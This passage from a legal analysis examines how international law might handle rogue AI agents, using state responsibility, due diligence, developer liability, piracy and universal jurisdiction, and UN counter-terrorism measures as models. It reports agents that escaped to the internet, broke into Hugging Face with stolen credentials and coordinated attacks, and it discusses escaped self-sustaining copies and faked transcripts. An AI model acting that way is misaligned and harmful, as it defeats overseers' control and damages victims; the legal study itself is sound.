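A state can become responsible for someone else's conduct by later adopting it as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and decided that the hostages should stay. The World Court therefore treated the continued occupation as Iran's act, though not the initial attack. A government could do something similar with a rogue AI, for instance by announcing that it will leave the AI running because the AI is damaging an enemy. Quietly collecting the secrets that the AI steals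 would probably not count as adoption, which takes more than benefiting from an act or approving of it. The government may still have broken a different duty by doing so.

### Due diligence and whether it covers AI agents

In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania had watched the channel so closely that it must have known about them, and had warned nobody. The court held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

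*Corfu Channel* is the most useful precedent for a rogue AI that no human directs, because the victim does not have to prove who was behind the attack. If copies of an AI are attacking Brazil from servers in another country, Brazil needs to show that the host government knew or must have known about the attacks and failed to take reasonable steps. The court held that a state's control of its territory does not prove that it knew, but that a victim who cannot investigate there may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

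States disagree about whether this duty already applies to computer networks, and the dispute carries over to AI. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international law experts, treats the duty as binding, as do France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. But in UN reports, governments have listed it among voluntary norms that states "should" follow. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to support a general obligation. Its position is important because so many of the leading AI developers are American.

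Scholars disagree about how far one can generalize from a few cases. Those who favour generalizing combine the *Corfu Channel* duty with the no-harm principle, which requires states to prevent significant cross-border damage even from lawful activities such as running a smelter. They argue that both duties are general and apply to new technologies without a new treaty. *A general obligation of due diligence* (2024), an unsigned blog post, objects that this automatically applies a "purported general obligation" to every kind of activity.

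The argument for a legal duty to act seems stronger once a government has been told about an attack. It would be odd if a state had to warn ships about mines but could ignore a precise report that an AI on its servers was attacking foreign hospitals. The sceptics have a better case about prevention. *Corfu Channel* does not oblige a government to inspect AI laboratories in case one loses control of a model. The no-harm principle might, but its best-known cases concern pollution and other physical damage.

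Even states that accept the duty only have to make a reasonable effort; they don't have to succeed. The World Court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change treats reasonableness as an objective standard, which a state cannot set for itself. It depends on factors such as the available scientific information, the relevant international standards and the seriousness of the risk. Shared technical standards for containing AI agents could therefore acquire some legal weight even if no treaty made them binding. A poor country with few investigators would have to do less than the United States.

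### Suing the developer

For most victims, a claim against the company is more practical than a claim against a state. A person who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the company was careless, that its carelessness caused the harm, and that the harm was foreseeable. Foreseeability may be the hardest to prove, because a developer can say that nobody could have predicted the particular route an agent took. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that accepting this defence would put the responsibility in the wrong place. The defence has also become less plausible, because before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May and take over an internal service by early July.

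Since January 2026, California's law AB 316 has also barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

Scholars disagree about how much more the law has to change. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks AI fits traditional liability law fairly well. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch limits the special problems to complex systems and systems that benefit third parties. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In a 2024 paper, Weil argued for strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, and for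 extra damages when a harmful incident could easily have become a much larger disaster. In December, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still found essential gaps, especially for model developers.

These gaps matter more because the Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Stanciuc reports that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents and that Congress is still drafting bills. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays.

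Lawsuits can also help with attribution, because American courts can order a company to hand over internal records. In this case, Hugging Face chose not to sue, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. CyberScoop reported in August that 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for more details and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena. A foreign victim could bring a case in an American court, but would first need to know which company to sue.

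### Tying each agent to someone who answers for it

Identifying which AI caused a harm is often harder than finding the owner of a car. *How to Count AIs*, a law article that begins from the question "Which AI Did It?", points out that AIs can copy themselves, split, merge and swarm. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found working passwords and later a way to make the servers reveal data. Another ran its own commands on the servers. Hundreds more joined in, and a few agents coordinated them by assigning separate parts of the attack. A court could ignore which agent did what because a single company ran them all. If the agents had belonged to five companies in three countries, the court would have had to divide the blame among the companies.

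Several proposals would link each agent to a person or company that is responsible for it. Covino and colleagues recommend persistent, verifiable identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure. The company that runs an agent could vouch for it with a digital certificate, and a bank or power company could refuse to deal with agents that lack one. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require systems for tracing agents now, before harms force the courts to improvise.

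Identifiers would work best for agents that follow the rules. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with other people's credentials, and an agent that steals passwords could presumably steal a certificate. The agents also impersonated one another on their message board, often enough that they devised a way to sign messages cryptographically. A certificate would still help against an escaped copy, because the developer could cancel it and every service that checked certificates would then reject the copy. The copy could keep using services that did not check, so the scheme would need wide participation across many countries.

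### When a state blames a rogue AI, or takes the blame for one

States have disguised their attacks as the work of non-state groups before. In April 2015 hackers calling themselves the Cyber Caliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamic State propaganda. French investigators soon suspected Russian hackers, and in 2018 Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. A government today could disguise an attack by saying that an AI had escaped from a laboratory, and after 2026 other governments would have to take that claim seriously.

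Blaming a state for harm that an AI caused on its own is at least as dangerous as the opposite mistake. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the agents in Hugging Face's systems had come from a Chinese company. Suppose the company then gave the same explanation as OpenAI, and it was true. The company could publish the prompts and the agents' recorded reasoning, but American officials would point out that Beijing could have ordered it to edit them. A capable AI could also write thousands of convincing fake transcripts.

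Records that the accused does not control are much harder to fake. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. A false set of transcripts would have to match those actions in content and timing, and also match the logs of every other company the agents had passed through. Victims and cloud providers therefore have good reason to preserve their logs and keep some details secret until the accused has handed over its own version. Investigators whom both governments trust could then compare the two. A match would show that the transcripts describe the real attack, though a state could still have deleted the order that started it from them.

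The law limits what a government can gain by falsely blaming a rogue AI. A government is responsible for its own military's agent even if the agent disobeyed, so it would have to say that the agent belonged to a private company or to nobody. If the agent is running on its territory, the government has then admitted that it knows about the attack, and under the *Corfu Channel* rule it should act to stop it. The victim can ask it to shut down the servers, preserve the evidence and let outside experts examine that evidence. A government that is telling the truth has good reason to do the first two. It may have honest reasons to keep outside experts out, such as military secrets on the same network, so a refusal is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove that the government is lying.

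A state that retaliates on a wrong guess bears the legal risk. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful steps, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that international law allows only against a state that is actually responsible. An honest mistake about who is responsible does not make them lawful. In court the accuser has to prove its case, and the International Court of Justice has demanded fully conclusive evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. These rules encourage caution, but they also help states that are good at hiding their part in an attack.

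If a copy has no operator, there may be no company with transcripts to publish. Investigators who seize one of its servers could identify the model from its weights and watch for incoming orders. Finding none would not prove that the AI acted on its own, because a person could have given it its aim months earlier, on a different machine, and never contacted it again. Once many copies were supporting themselves, knowing whether a person or state was behind them would matter less for stopping them, since even whoever started them might be unable to do so. It would still affect who should pay for the harm and whether other governments could trust the state where the AI came from to help with the response.

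## Universal jurisdiction: from piracy to rogue AI

To try a crime, a state normally needs a connection to it, for example because it happened on the state's territory or because the suspect or victim is a citizen. Universal jurisdiction is the right of any state to try a crime without such a connection. For centuries it covered only piracy. Lawyers later extended it to crimes such as genocide and torture, and some would add terrorism and hacking. Attacks by a rogue AI on many countries at once might seem an obvious next step.

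### The phrase and the legal rule

Writers on piracy often justify universal jurisdiction by calling the pirate *hostis humani generis*, an "enemy of all mankind". The idea goes back to the Roman politician Cicero, who in 44 BC called pirates the common enemy of all. The passage, which Tarwacka quotes, is about oaths, not about who may put a pirate on trial. Cicero argued that a captive who swears to pay pirates a ransom and then keeps the money commits no fraud, because nobody owes a pirate the good faith due to an enemy in war.

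*Hostes humani generis* ("enemies of humankind"; Alcaide Fernández, 2012) cites the seventeenth-century Dutch lawyer Hugo Grotius for the view that any state may try a pirate anywhere, but also notes that no treaty uses the phrase. Governments did not always treat sea robbers as everyone's enemies. Elizabeth I of England outlawed pirates while licensing private ships, known as privateers, to raid Spanish trade. European powers renounced privateering only in 1856.

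Lawyers and judges sometimes took the phrase further than the law did. In 1820 a lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that a pirate "is of no nation or state". In 1934 the Privy Council, then the highest court for British colonies, concluded in a case from Hong Kong that a failed robbery could still be piracy. Armed Chinese men had chased a Chinese cargo junk on the high seas without catching it. The Council also described a pirate as "no longer a national" of any state. Neither description is literally true today. A pirate ship keeps its nationality unless the law of its flag state provides otherwise, and its crew remain citizens of their own countries.

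The *Lotus* case of 1927 concerned a collision that killed eight Turks, and piracy came up only as a comparison. According to Judge Moore's dissent, the judges split six to six and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. Moore wrote that any nation may capture and punish a pirate as an "enemy of all mankind", because pirates operate on the high seas, which no nation has the right or duty to police. Judge Altamira, who also dissented, put piracy and the slave trade among the rare exceptions that a "common danger" can justify.

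The choice between these explanations matters for AI. If universal jurisdiction exists because nobody polices the high seas, it has little bearing on an AI running on servers in Virginia or Frankfurt. If a common danger is enough to justify it, it could cover a rogue AI wherever it runs. The law fits Moore's explanation better. A sailor who murders a shipmate commits a worse crime than a pirate who steals cargo, yet the murder gives other states no right to board the ship. *Piracy and universal jurisdiction* also argues that jurisdiction over piracy does not depend on how heinous the crime is.

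### What the law of the sea allows

The current rules on piracy are in Articles 100 to 107 and 110 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. They descend from a draft that Harvard Law School published in 1932. Petrig (2015) traces in *Piracy* how the International Law Commission took over that draft in the 1950s, partly by translating it into French. Hardly anyone then expected piracy to return as a serious problem.

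An act is piracy under Article 101 if it meets five conditions:

- It is an illegal act of violence or detention, or an act of depredation (plunder).
- The attackers act for private ends.
- They are the crew or passengers of a private ship or aircraft.
- They attack another ship or aircraft, or the people or property on board.
- The attack takes place on the high seas. For this purpose these begin where a state's territorial sea ends, at most 12 nautical miles from the coast.

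Lawyers disagree most about the meaning of "private ends". Some think the phrase excludes political violence, while others think it covers any act that no state has authorized. An American appeals court took the broader view in 2013, when it held that activists who rammed Japanese whaling ships for moral reasons could be pirates.

The fourth condition, often called the two-ship rule, means that passengers who hijack their own ship are not pirates. In 2015 an arbitral tribunal applied the rule to Greenpeace activists who had tried to climb a Russian oil platform, and found that this was not piracy because the platform was not a ship. Article 101 also covers attacks on people or property "in a place outside the jurisdiction of any State", a provision its drafters intended for places such as unclaimed islands. Hartmann, in *When sabotage becomes piracy* (2026), argues that this provision could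 also cover undersea cables, but concedes that states have not yet adopted that reading.

Suppose a French frigate meets a trawler registered in Panama, and the frigate's captain suspects the trawler's crew of robbing a tanker.

1. Under Article 110, the frigate may send an officer to board the trawler if there are reasonable grounds for suspicion. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the trawler did nothing to justify it, its owner is entitled to compensation.
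2. Under Article 105, France may seize the trawler, arrest the people on board and try them in its own courts. The courts may also decide what happens to the ship, but must respect the rights of third parties who acted in good faith.
3. Article 107 reserves the seizure for warships, military aircraft and other clearly marked government craft with authority to do it. A private security company could not seize the trawler on France's behalf.
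4. Under Article 106, France is liable to Panama for any loss or damage if it seized the trawler without adequate grounds.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not require France to prosecute anyone for piracy. Article 100 requires states to cooperate against piracy "to the fullest possible extent", but Article 105 says only that they "may" act. The Institute of International Law's *Piracy, Present Problems* (2023), a resolution by a private body of scholars, goes further. It would have a state that detains a suspect either submit the case to its prosecutors or transfer the suspect to a state that will investigate.

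The International Law Commission is drafting articles on piracy. Fife (2026), in *Prevention and Repression of Piracy and Armed Robbery at Sea*, reported in July that the drafting committee would require states to establish jurisdiction over piracy but would not require them to exercise it. The committee also avoided the term "universal jurisdiction", to stay out of the wider debate about what it means.

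### How often states have used the power

States have rarely tried pirates with whom they had no connection. *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction* (Kontorovich 2019) restates a 2010 count by Eugene Kontorovich and Steven Art, which found that fewer than 1 percent of pirate attacks on the high seas between 1998 and 2007 led to a prosecution under universal jurisdiction. The share rose after Somali piracy surged in 2008 but stayed below 4 percent, even though warships from many countries were patrolling the area. The rates are low partly because many pirates got away, and not only because governments were unwilling to prosecute.

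Garrod (2019), in *The Emergence of "Universal Jurisdiction" in Response to Somali Piracy*, counted suspects instead of attacks. Over ten years from 2006, 23 states prosecuted 1,248 people:

| Who prosecuted | Share of all suspects |
|---|---|
| 13 states whose navies seized suspects | 22% |
| Somalia, the suspects' own country | About 34% |
| Nine other states in the region | About 44% |

Somalia did not need universal jurisdiction to prosecute pirates who were its own citizens, because any state may try its own citizens. According to Garrod, the naval powers prosecuted when pirates had harmed their own ships, citizens or companies. The other states in the region had a close connection to the case or acted for a naval power under an agreement, in return for money and other benefits.

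Garrod concludes that universal jurisdiction as most scholars describe it does not exist in customary law, the law that states create through consistent practice. On this view, a state needs a real interest in the case but does not have to prove it in court. The figures show that states seldom prosecute pirates when they have no interest of their own in the case. They are weaker evidence that states have no right to do so, because states can hold a right and use it only when it suits them. When a Kenyan court tried Somalis for attacking a German ship, there was no Kenyan victim. Germany may have had a strong interest in the trial, but the Kenyan court still needed its own legal basis for hearing the case.

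### Why a right to prosecute led to so few trials

A state that tries a foreign pirate bears the whole cost of a trial that mostly benefits others. The witnesses may be sailors who have since gone home to several countries, and a court usually cannot force them to return to testify. The state also has to pay for interpreters and perhaps years of imprisonment. Every other state has the same right to prosecute, so each can wait for another to do it. Navies off Somalia often disarmed suspects and let them go, so catching them was not the only difficulty. According to a 2014 survey of 33 officials, quoted by Kontorovich, the first question after almost every attack was still whether anyone was interested in prosecuting it, and often no one was.

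This reluctance is old. In the 1830s the British navy captured pirates who had robbed an American ship, and Britain sent them to the United States for trial. Their lawyer found the pursuit so odd that he speculated about the British captain's "mysterious" motives. A century later Britain made its own shipping companies in China pay for protection against pirates.

Kontorovich thinks universal jurisdiction over piracy has survived because it solves practical problems for states that have a stake in a case. Pirates used to conceal their nationality, and the rule spared prosecutors from proving it. Today a shipping company often registers its ships in another country, so the company's own government cannot base jurisdiction on the flag when pirates attack them.

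If Kontorovich is right, making rogue AI a universal crime might change little in practice. An AI that harmed companies in thirty countries would already give thirty states ordinary jurisdiction, because the damage occurred on their territory. Those states might still lack the evidence, the money or the suspect, and a wider right to prosecute would not provide them.

### Extending the rule beyond piracy

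The slave trade was the first major test of whether states would accept another crime as piracy. Britain began to press for this at the Congress of Verona in 1822. British law has classed slave trading on the high seas as piracy since the early nineteenth century (Shearer, 2017, *Piracy*), but a national law could not give the navy rights over foreign ships. In 1817 a British court had ruled that the navy could not search a French slave ship in peacetime without France's consent. Britain therefore obtained consent one government at a time, and by 1882 more than fifty bilateral agreements allowed searches of suspected slave ships.

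Several of the treaties set up mixed courts, with judges from Britain and the other country. These courts heard more than 600 cases and freed nearly 80,000 people. They could confiscate a slave ship but not punish its crew. Even now, the law of the sea lets a country's warships board a suspected foreign slave ship, but does not let that country seize the ship or try the crew as it could with pirates.

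The trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organized the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, did much to extend universal jurisdiction to atrocities. Israeli agents abducted him in Argentina in 1960. The abduction broke the *Lotus* rule against exercising power on another state's territory, and the Security Council asked Israel to make reparation to Argentina. Israel tried Eichmann in Jerusalem in 1961. Israel had not existed when he committed his crimes, and its courts relied both on universal jurisdiction, with piracy as the precedent, and on Israel's connection to the Jewish people. They convicted him of offenses including crimes against humanity, and Israel hanged him in 1962.

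In his earlier article *The Piracy Analogy*, Kontorovich disputes the use of piracy as a precedent for trying atrocities. Pirates act for themselves on seas that belong to no state, whereas atrocities usually involve officials acting in their own country, so trying them intrudes much more on another state. Such trials have also been rare. Máximo Langer's study found 1,051 possible defendants in complaints and cases since the Eichmann case, but only 32 trials. All but eight of the trials concerned Nazis, Rwandans or people from the former Yugoslavia, whom few governments wanted to protect.

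States have been negotiating a comprehensive UN convention on terrorism for more than two decades, but still disagree about whether it should cover armed resistance to foreign occupation and the conduct of national armies. They have, however, adopted separate treaties on specific acts such as hijacking aircraft, taking hostages and bombing public places. Most of these treaties require a state that finds a suspect on its territory to prosecute or extradite them, so they serve much of the purpose of universal jurisdiction without defining terrorism.

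*Hostis Humani Generi* (Burgess, 2006) proposed getting past the deadlock by treating organized terrorists as pirates, so that states could pursue them inside other countries without infringing those countries' sovereignty. This misreads the law of piracy, which lets states seize pirates only on the high seas and in other places outside any state's jurisdiction. A navy that chases pirates into another state's waters needs that state's consent or the Security Council's authorization.

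Parker's *Piracy on the Internet High Seas* argues that any state that gets hold of a hacker should be able to try him. Its main example is the Lovebug virus of 2000, which caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide. The virus's author, who was in the Philippines, escaped prosecution because the country had no law against what he had done. But the United States could already claim jurisdiction over damage on its own territory, and universal jurisdiction would not have brought the suspect to an American court. A criminal law in the Philippines would have helped. One advantage of Parker's proposal, though, is that hackers sheltering in Russia would have to avoid more countries when they travel.

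Rho (2007), in *Blackbeards of the Twenty-First Century*, called cyberspace the modern "high seas" but thought states had not yet defined cybercrime precisely enough for the analogy to have full legal effect. The comparison fits how data crosses borders, but almost all the computers that hold the data are within some country's territory.

### Selective justice and the danger of outlawry

Critics of universal jurisdiction complain that powerful countries use it against weaker ones. African governments have objected to European warrants for African officials, and Kontorovich finds that only Western European states have used it for war crimes and human rights offenses in recent practice. One exception is Senegal, where a court it set up with the African Union convicted Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad, of crimes against humanity in 2016. Belgium narrowed its universal jurisdiction law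 in 2003 under American pressure, after people filed complaints against American leaders.

One reply is that all criminal justice is selective, and a torturer is still guilty even if another torturer is better protected. Most recent European cases have also involved suspects who had moved to Europe and could not safely be sent home. Trying them keeps the host country from becoming a refuge for war criminals. The reply is much weaker if a government chooses defendants for political reasons, because they may then be innocent.

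Calling a suspect an "enemy of mankind" may also lead a government to kill or detain them without trial. *'God's Friend, the Whole World's Enemy'* (2018) describes how pirates were literally outlaws, people whom the law did not protect. Modern piracy law gives little support for such treatment. It provides for prosecution in court, and the Institute of International Law's resolution calls for fair trials, limits on force, and no transfer of suspects to countries where they are likely to face torture.

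Deleting a rogue AI does not deny anyone a trial under present law, but treating it as an enemy of mankind could endanger the people around it. Officials may extend the label to a programmer who once worked on the AI or a customer whose files are on the same server.

### The piracy definition applied to a rogue AI

Two hypothetical attacks show the scope of the existing definition of piracy. In the first, a copy of an AI running on rented servers disables a hospital's computers. In the second, an AI steers an uncrewed boat into a freighter in the middle of the Indian Ocean.

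| Condition | AI on servers attacks a hospital | AI steers a boat into a freighter |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, detention or depredation | Arguable | Yes |
| Private ends | Probably, if no state authorized it | Probably, if no state authorized it |
| Crew or passengers of a private ship | No | Disputed, as nobody is on board |
| Attack on another ship | No | Yes |
| High seas | No | Yes |

The AI's attack on the hospital does not count as piracy under the rule for ships, because neither the servers nor the hospital is a ship. It also does not count under the alternative rule for places outside every state's jurisdiction, because both are on some state's territory. Moving the servers onto a ship would put the AI on the high seas, but the hospital would still be on land.

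The International Law Commission's drafting committee agreed that an autonomous craft can commit piracy, and Fife's statement specifies that "autonomous" covers craft that AI controls. However, the committee has not made the AI a defendant. Its draft still provides for arresting "the persons concerned", and there may be no such persons when AI controls the craft. Under the present convention, whether a vessel is a pirate ship also depends on what the people in dominant control intend to do with it. A court would have to stretch that wording if no person was in control.

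Under Article 102 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship whose crew has mutinied and taken control counts as a private ship if it commits piracy. One could argue that a naval drone whose AI has stopped obeying its commanders is in much the same position. If so, other navies could seize it as a pirate ship, but its government might still have to pay for the damage.

### A right to try with nobody to try

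Even if states agreed that every court could try a rogue AI, a criminal trial normally requires a defendant who acted with a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, argues that AI lacks the awareness this requires and that punishing it would be incoherent. Some scholars would consider punishing AI for what they call "hard AI crimes", where no person's wrongdoing explains the harm. But convicting a program would achieve little, because a court could order someone to delete it instead.

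When nobody is operating a rogue AI, universal jurisdiction can reach only people who were involved with it earlier, such as someone who released it deliberately. If the AI escaped by accident and nobody was reckless, there is no one to prosecute. If several teams built, tested and ran the system, prosecutors may be unable to show that any one person had the necessary intent.

The right to seize a pirate ship is a closer parallel, because a court can confiscate a ship without convicting anyone. In 1844 the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the *Malek Adhel*, an American brig whose captain had attacked other ships. The owners had known nothing about the attacks, but the court treated the vessel itself "as the offender", though it let them keep the cargo. The mixed courts for the slave trade also confiscated ships whose crews they could not punish.

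A rule for servers could follow the same pattern. Given good evidence that a machine was running a rogue AI, a judge could order even an innocent owner to isolate it and preserve a copy as evidence. Other customers would get their data back, as the *Malek Adhel*'s owners got their cargo back, and a government that acted without adequate grounds would pay for the loss, as under Article 106. This would be most useful in the self-sustaining case, where taking away the AI's machines matters more than finding someone to punish.

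The parallel with piracy fails on location because a server is always in some state's territory. A foreign navy loses the right to seize a pirate ship once the ship enters another state's territorial sea. Similarly, the host state's courts can order a server's seizure under their own law, but a foreign government needs the host state's consent or another legal basis, even to act remotely.

### A treaty on releasing or supporting rogue AI

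States could make it a crime for people to release or support a rogue AI, and leave the AI itself out of the criminal law. The hijacking and hostage treaties offer a better model for this than the law of piracy. All parties would adopt the same offense, and a state that found a suspect on its territory would have to extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. This would make one state responsible, whereas the law of piracy lets every state wait for another to act. The shared offense would also prevent a repeat of the Lovebug case, in which the suspect's own country had no suitable law.

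The drafters would have to define the offense by concrete acts, because "rogue AI" could cause as much disagreement as "terrorism" has. These acts might include deliberately giving an AI the means to run and copy itself where nobody can shut it down, or knowingly supplying it with money or servers afterwards. Recklessness is harder to define. A treaty that left it out would not cover a laboratory that ignored obvious warnings, but a loose definition could expose engineers to prosecution abroad for an ordinary mistake. None of the agent break-ins of 2026 seems to have involved a deliberate release, so a treaty limited to deliberate acts would probably not have applied to them.

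A government could also abuse the treaty to arrest a rival's engineers. In 2018 Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the Chinese company Huawei, on an ordinary US extradition request over alleged fraud. Within days China detained two Canadians, and it held them for almost three years. If any country could arrest an American or Chinese AI researcher at an airport, both governments would have good reason to reject the treaty, and without them it would not cover the states where the leading developers are based. Giving the suspect's own state the first chance to prosecute would make the treaty easier for both to accept, but that state could then protect its companies with a half-hearted investigation.

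If the AI has a known owner, such a treaty would add little, since governments can already find the company and usually have jurisdiction over it. It would be more useful against someone who released an AI and then fled, although convicting that person would not stop the copies. Against a self-sustaining AI, the treaty's ban on support might help most, because the AI would need to buy computing power from companies run by people. But many of those people would not know they were serving a rogue AI, particularly if it posed as an ordinary customer. The treaty could therefore make it a crime to keep serving the AI after an official warning that identified the account and set out the evidence.

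## How Security Council Resolution 1373 bound every state to act against terrorism

A treaty against supporting rogue AI would bind only the states that joined it, and joining can take years. The UN General Assembly adopted a treaty against the financing of terrorism in December 1999. It needed 22 ratifications to take effect and had four when al-Qaida attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. Seventeen days later, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which imposed some of the treaty's main provisions on every UN member at once. The vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), and the Council held no debate first.

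The Council had used Chapter VII many times before, but in response to particular crises, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Resolution 1373 names no country or group and has no end date. It treats any act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace, so the duties it creates apply regardless of who carried out the September attacks or whether that danger has passed.

### What states must do

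In Council resolutions, "decides" introduces an order, while "calls upon" usually introduces a request. Under the orders in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)*, every state must:

- make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts, if the person intends that use or knows of it;
- freeze "without delay" the assets of people who commit or facilitate such acts, and stop anyone on its territory from offering them financial services;
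- deny safe haven to those who finance, plan, support or commit terrorist acts;
- stop terrorists from moving across borders, through border controls and checks on identity papers;
- bring those involved to justice, and help other states with investigations and evidence;
- take steps to prevent attacks, including by giving other states early warning.

The resolution's requests include exchanging operational information faster and joining the existing treaties on terrorism. The binding part includes early warnings and help with criminal cases, but not routine exchanges of intelligence, which an early analysis by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, described as mandatory. The Council also called on each state to send a report within 90 days, but did not order it to.

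### Reports and inspections

States sent their reports to a new Counter-Terrorism Committee, which includes all fifteen Council members. By mid-2003 all 191 UN members had sent at least one, an unusually high rate for the UN. Because officials were describing their own laws, the reports were weaker evidence of what governments did than of what their laws said. The committee's follow-up questions were harder to answer, and dozens of states were soon late with their replies. Some small states had too few lawyers to write them.

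In 2004 the Council gave the Committee a professional staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate. Its experts have visited more than 100 countries to see how border posts, prosecutors and bank regulators work. They need the government's consent for each visit, and their findings stay confidential unless the government agrees to publish them. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador who first chaired the Committee, insisted that it was not a tribunal, and the Committee has never formally declared a state in breach. A government that ignored the Committee risked some embarrassment and perhaps the loss of technical help.

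### Where the real costs came from

Sanctions on named people hurt much more. The Council began them in October 1999 with Resolution 1267, which froze the assets of the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, for refusing to hand over Osama bin Laden. It later extended the sanctions to al-Qaida and its associates anywhere in the world. A government proposes a name, which goes on the list unless a Council member objects. Every state must then freeze the person's assets and refuse them entry. These measures hurt the listed person, but a government that overlooks an account seldom suffers for it.

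States themselves began to lose money when banks became involved. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, added standards on terrorist financing in October 2001. It assesses each country and publishes the names of those with serious deficiencies. Countries on its "grey list" have promised reforms under closer monitoring. For the worst cases on its "black list", such as Iran and North Korea, it asks other states to take countermeasures. FATF is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone, but banks read the lists and make transfers to those countries slower and more expensive. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP.

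Resolution 1373 had forbidden safe havens since 2001, but Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, lived mostly in the open in Pakistan for years after the Security Council put him on the 1267 list in 2008. FATF grey-listed Pakistan in June 2018. A Pakistani court convicted Saeed of financing terrorism in February 2020, and FATF took the country off the grey list in 2022. The timing suggests that grey-listing led Pakistan to act when Resolution 1373 had not, although American and Indian pressure probably also played a part.

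FATF is gentler with powerful states. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible mark for its rules on finding out who really owns a company, but FATF never put the country on a list. According to FATF's membership page, the members suspended Russia on 24 February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. But they repeatedly declined Ukraine's request to blacklist Russia.

### What changed after 2001

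Human Rights Watch counted more than 140 governments that had enacted or revised counter-terrorism legislation by 2012, and the 1999 treaty now has more than 180 parties. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in 2019 that FATF's lists made states more likely to criminalize terrorist financing. FATF reported in 2022 that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory rules on paper, up from 36 percent ten years earlier, but it was much more critical of how well countries applied them.

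Governments froze little money, and they froze most of it early. UN monitors reported in August 2002 that governments had frozen about $112 million in the three months after the attacks but only about $10 million in the next eight. By then al-Qaida had had time to move its money out of banks. The amount frozen is also a poor measure of prevention. The September 11 attacks cost their planners between $400,000 and $500,000, and the hijackers kept their share in ordinary American bank accounts without arousing suspicion. The American commission that investigated the attacks concluded that tracking terrorists' money was more useful for finding them than for cutting off their funds.

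Deaths from terrorism rose from 3,329 in 2000 to 32,685 in 2014, according to the Institute for Economics and Peace. The resolution is hard to blame for this, since nearly four-fifths of the deaths in 2014 occurred in five countries, most of them at war, and nobody knows how many people would have died without the resolution. But Islamic State, one of the deadliest groups, raised hundreds of millions of dollars from oil, taxes and looted banks in territory it controlled, where freezing orders had no effect. Better research might separate these influences, but little exists. When Cynthia Lum and two colleagues reviewed more than 20,000 publications on terrorism in 2006, they found only seven evaluations of counter-terrorism measures that met even moderate standards, mostly of measures such as airport screening and military retaliation.

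The resolution therefore has a good record of getting states to pass laws, and a better one of getting them to enforce those laws where FATF penalized neglect. It remains unknown whether the laws prevented many attacks.

### Fifteen governments making law for the rest

States normally accept new legal duties by joining treaties. Critics of Resolution 1373 argue that the UN Charter lets the Security Council respond to particular threats but does not authorize it to write permanent rules. They add that the five permanent members can veto any rule they would find inconvenient. Defenders answer that every UN member has agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and that the Charter does not limit a "threat to the peace" to a single crisis.

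Every member state sent a report when it could have refused in protest, which favours the resolution's defenders. The Council was also more careful with its next such measure, Resolution 1540 of April 2004, which requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. The Council held an open debate in which about fifty countries spoke before it adopted the resolution, and it defined the main terms in the text.

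Resolution 1373 does not define terrorism. Its drafters did not include the definition from the 1999 treaty, and agreement was probably quicker because each government could decide whom to call a terrorist. Some governments have used that freedom against their opponents. In January 2022 Russia added Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader, to its official list of terrorists and extremists, whose accounts Russian banks must freeze. In 2020 Turkey cited FATF's standards when it gave its interior ministry new powers over charities and campaign groups.

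Such governments would have persecuted their critics anyway, and Navalny was already in prison. But the international rules gave them a respectable justification, and foreign banks and police may act on a designation without knowing how it came about. In 2003 the Council told states to respect human rights when they fight terrorism, and in 2004 it described the acts it meant, without making the description a binding definition. The disagreement has lasted, and before the Council marked the 25th anniversary of the attacks, its members had tense talks over which groups a joint statement should mention, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

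### The Kadi case

The UN added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to the 1267 list in October 2001. The European Union froze his assets without telling him the evidence, and the UN had no court or official he could appeal to. At the time, Council members had only 48 hours to object to a name and often received little information about it.

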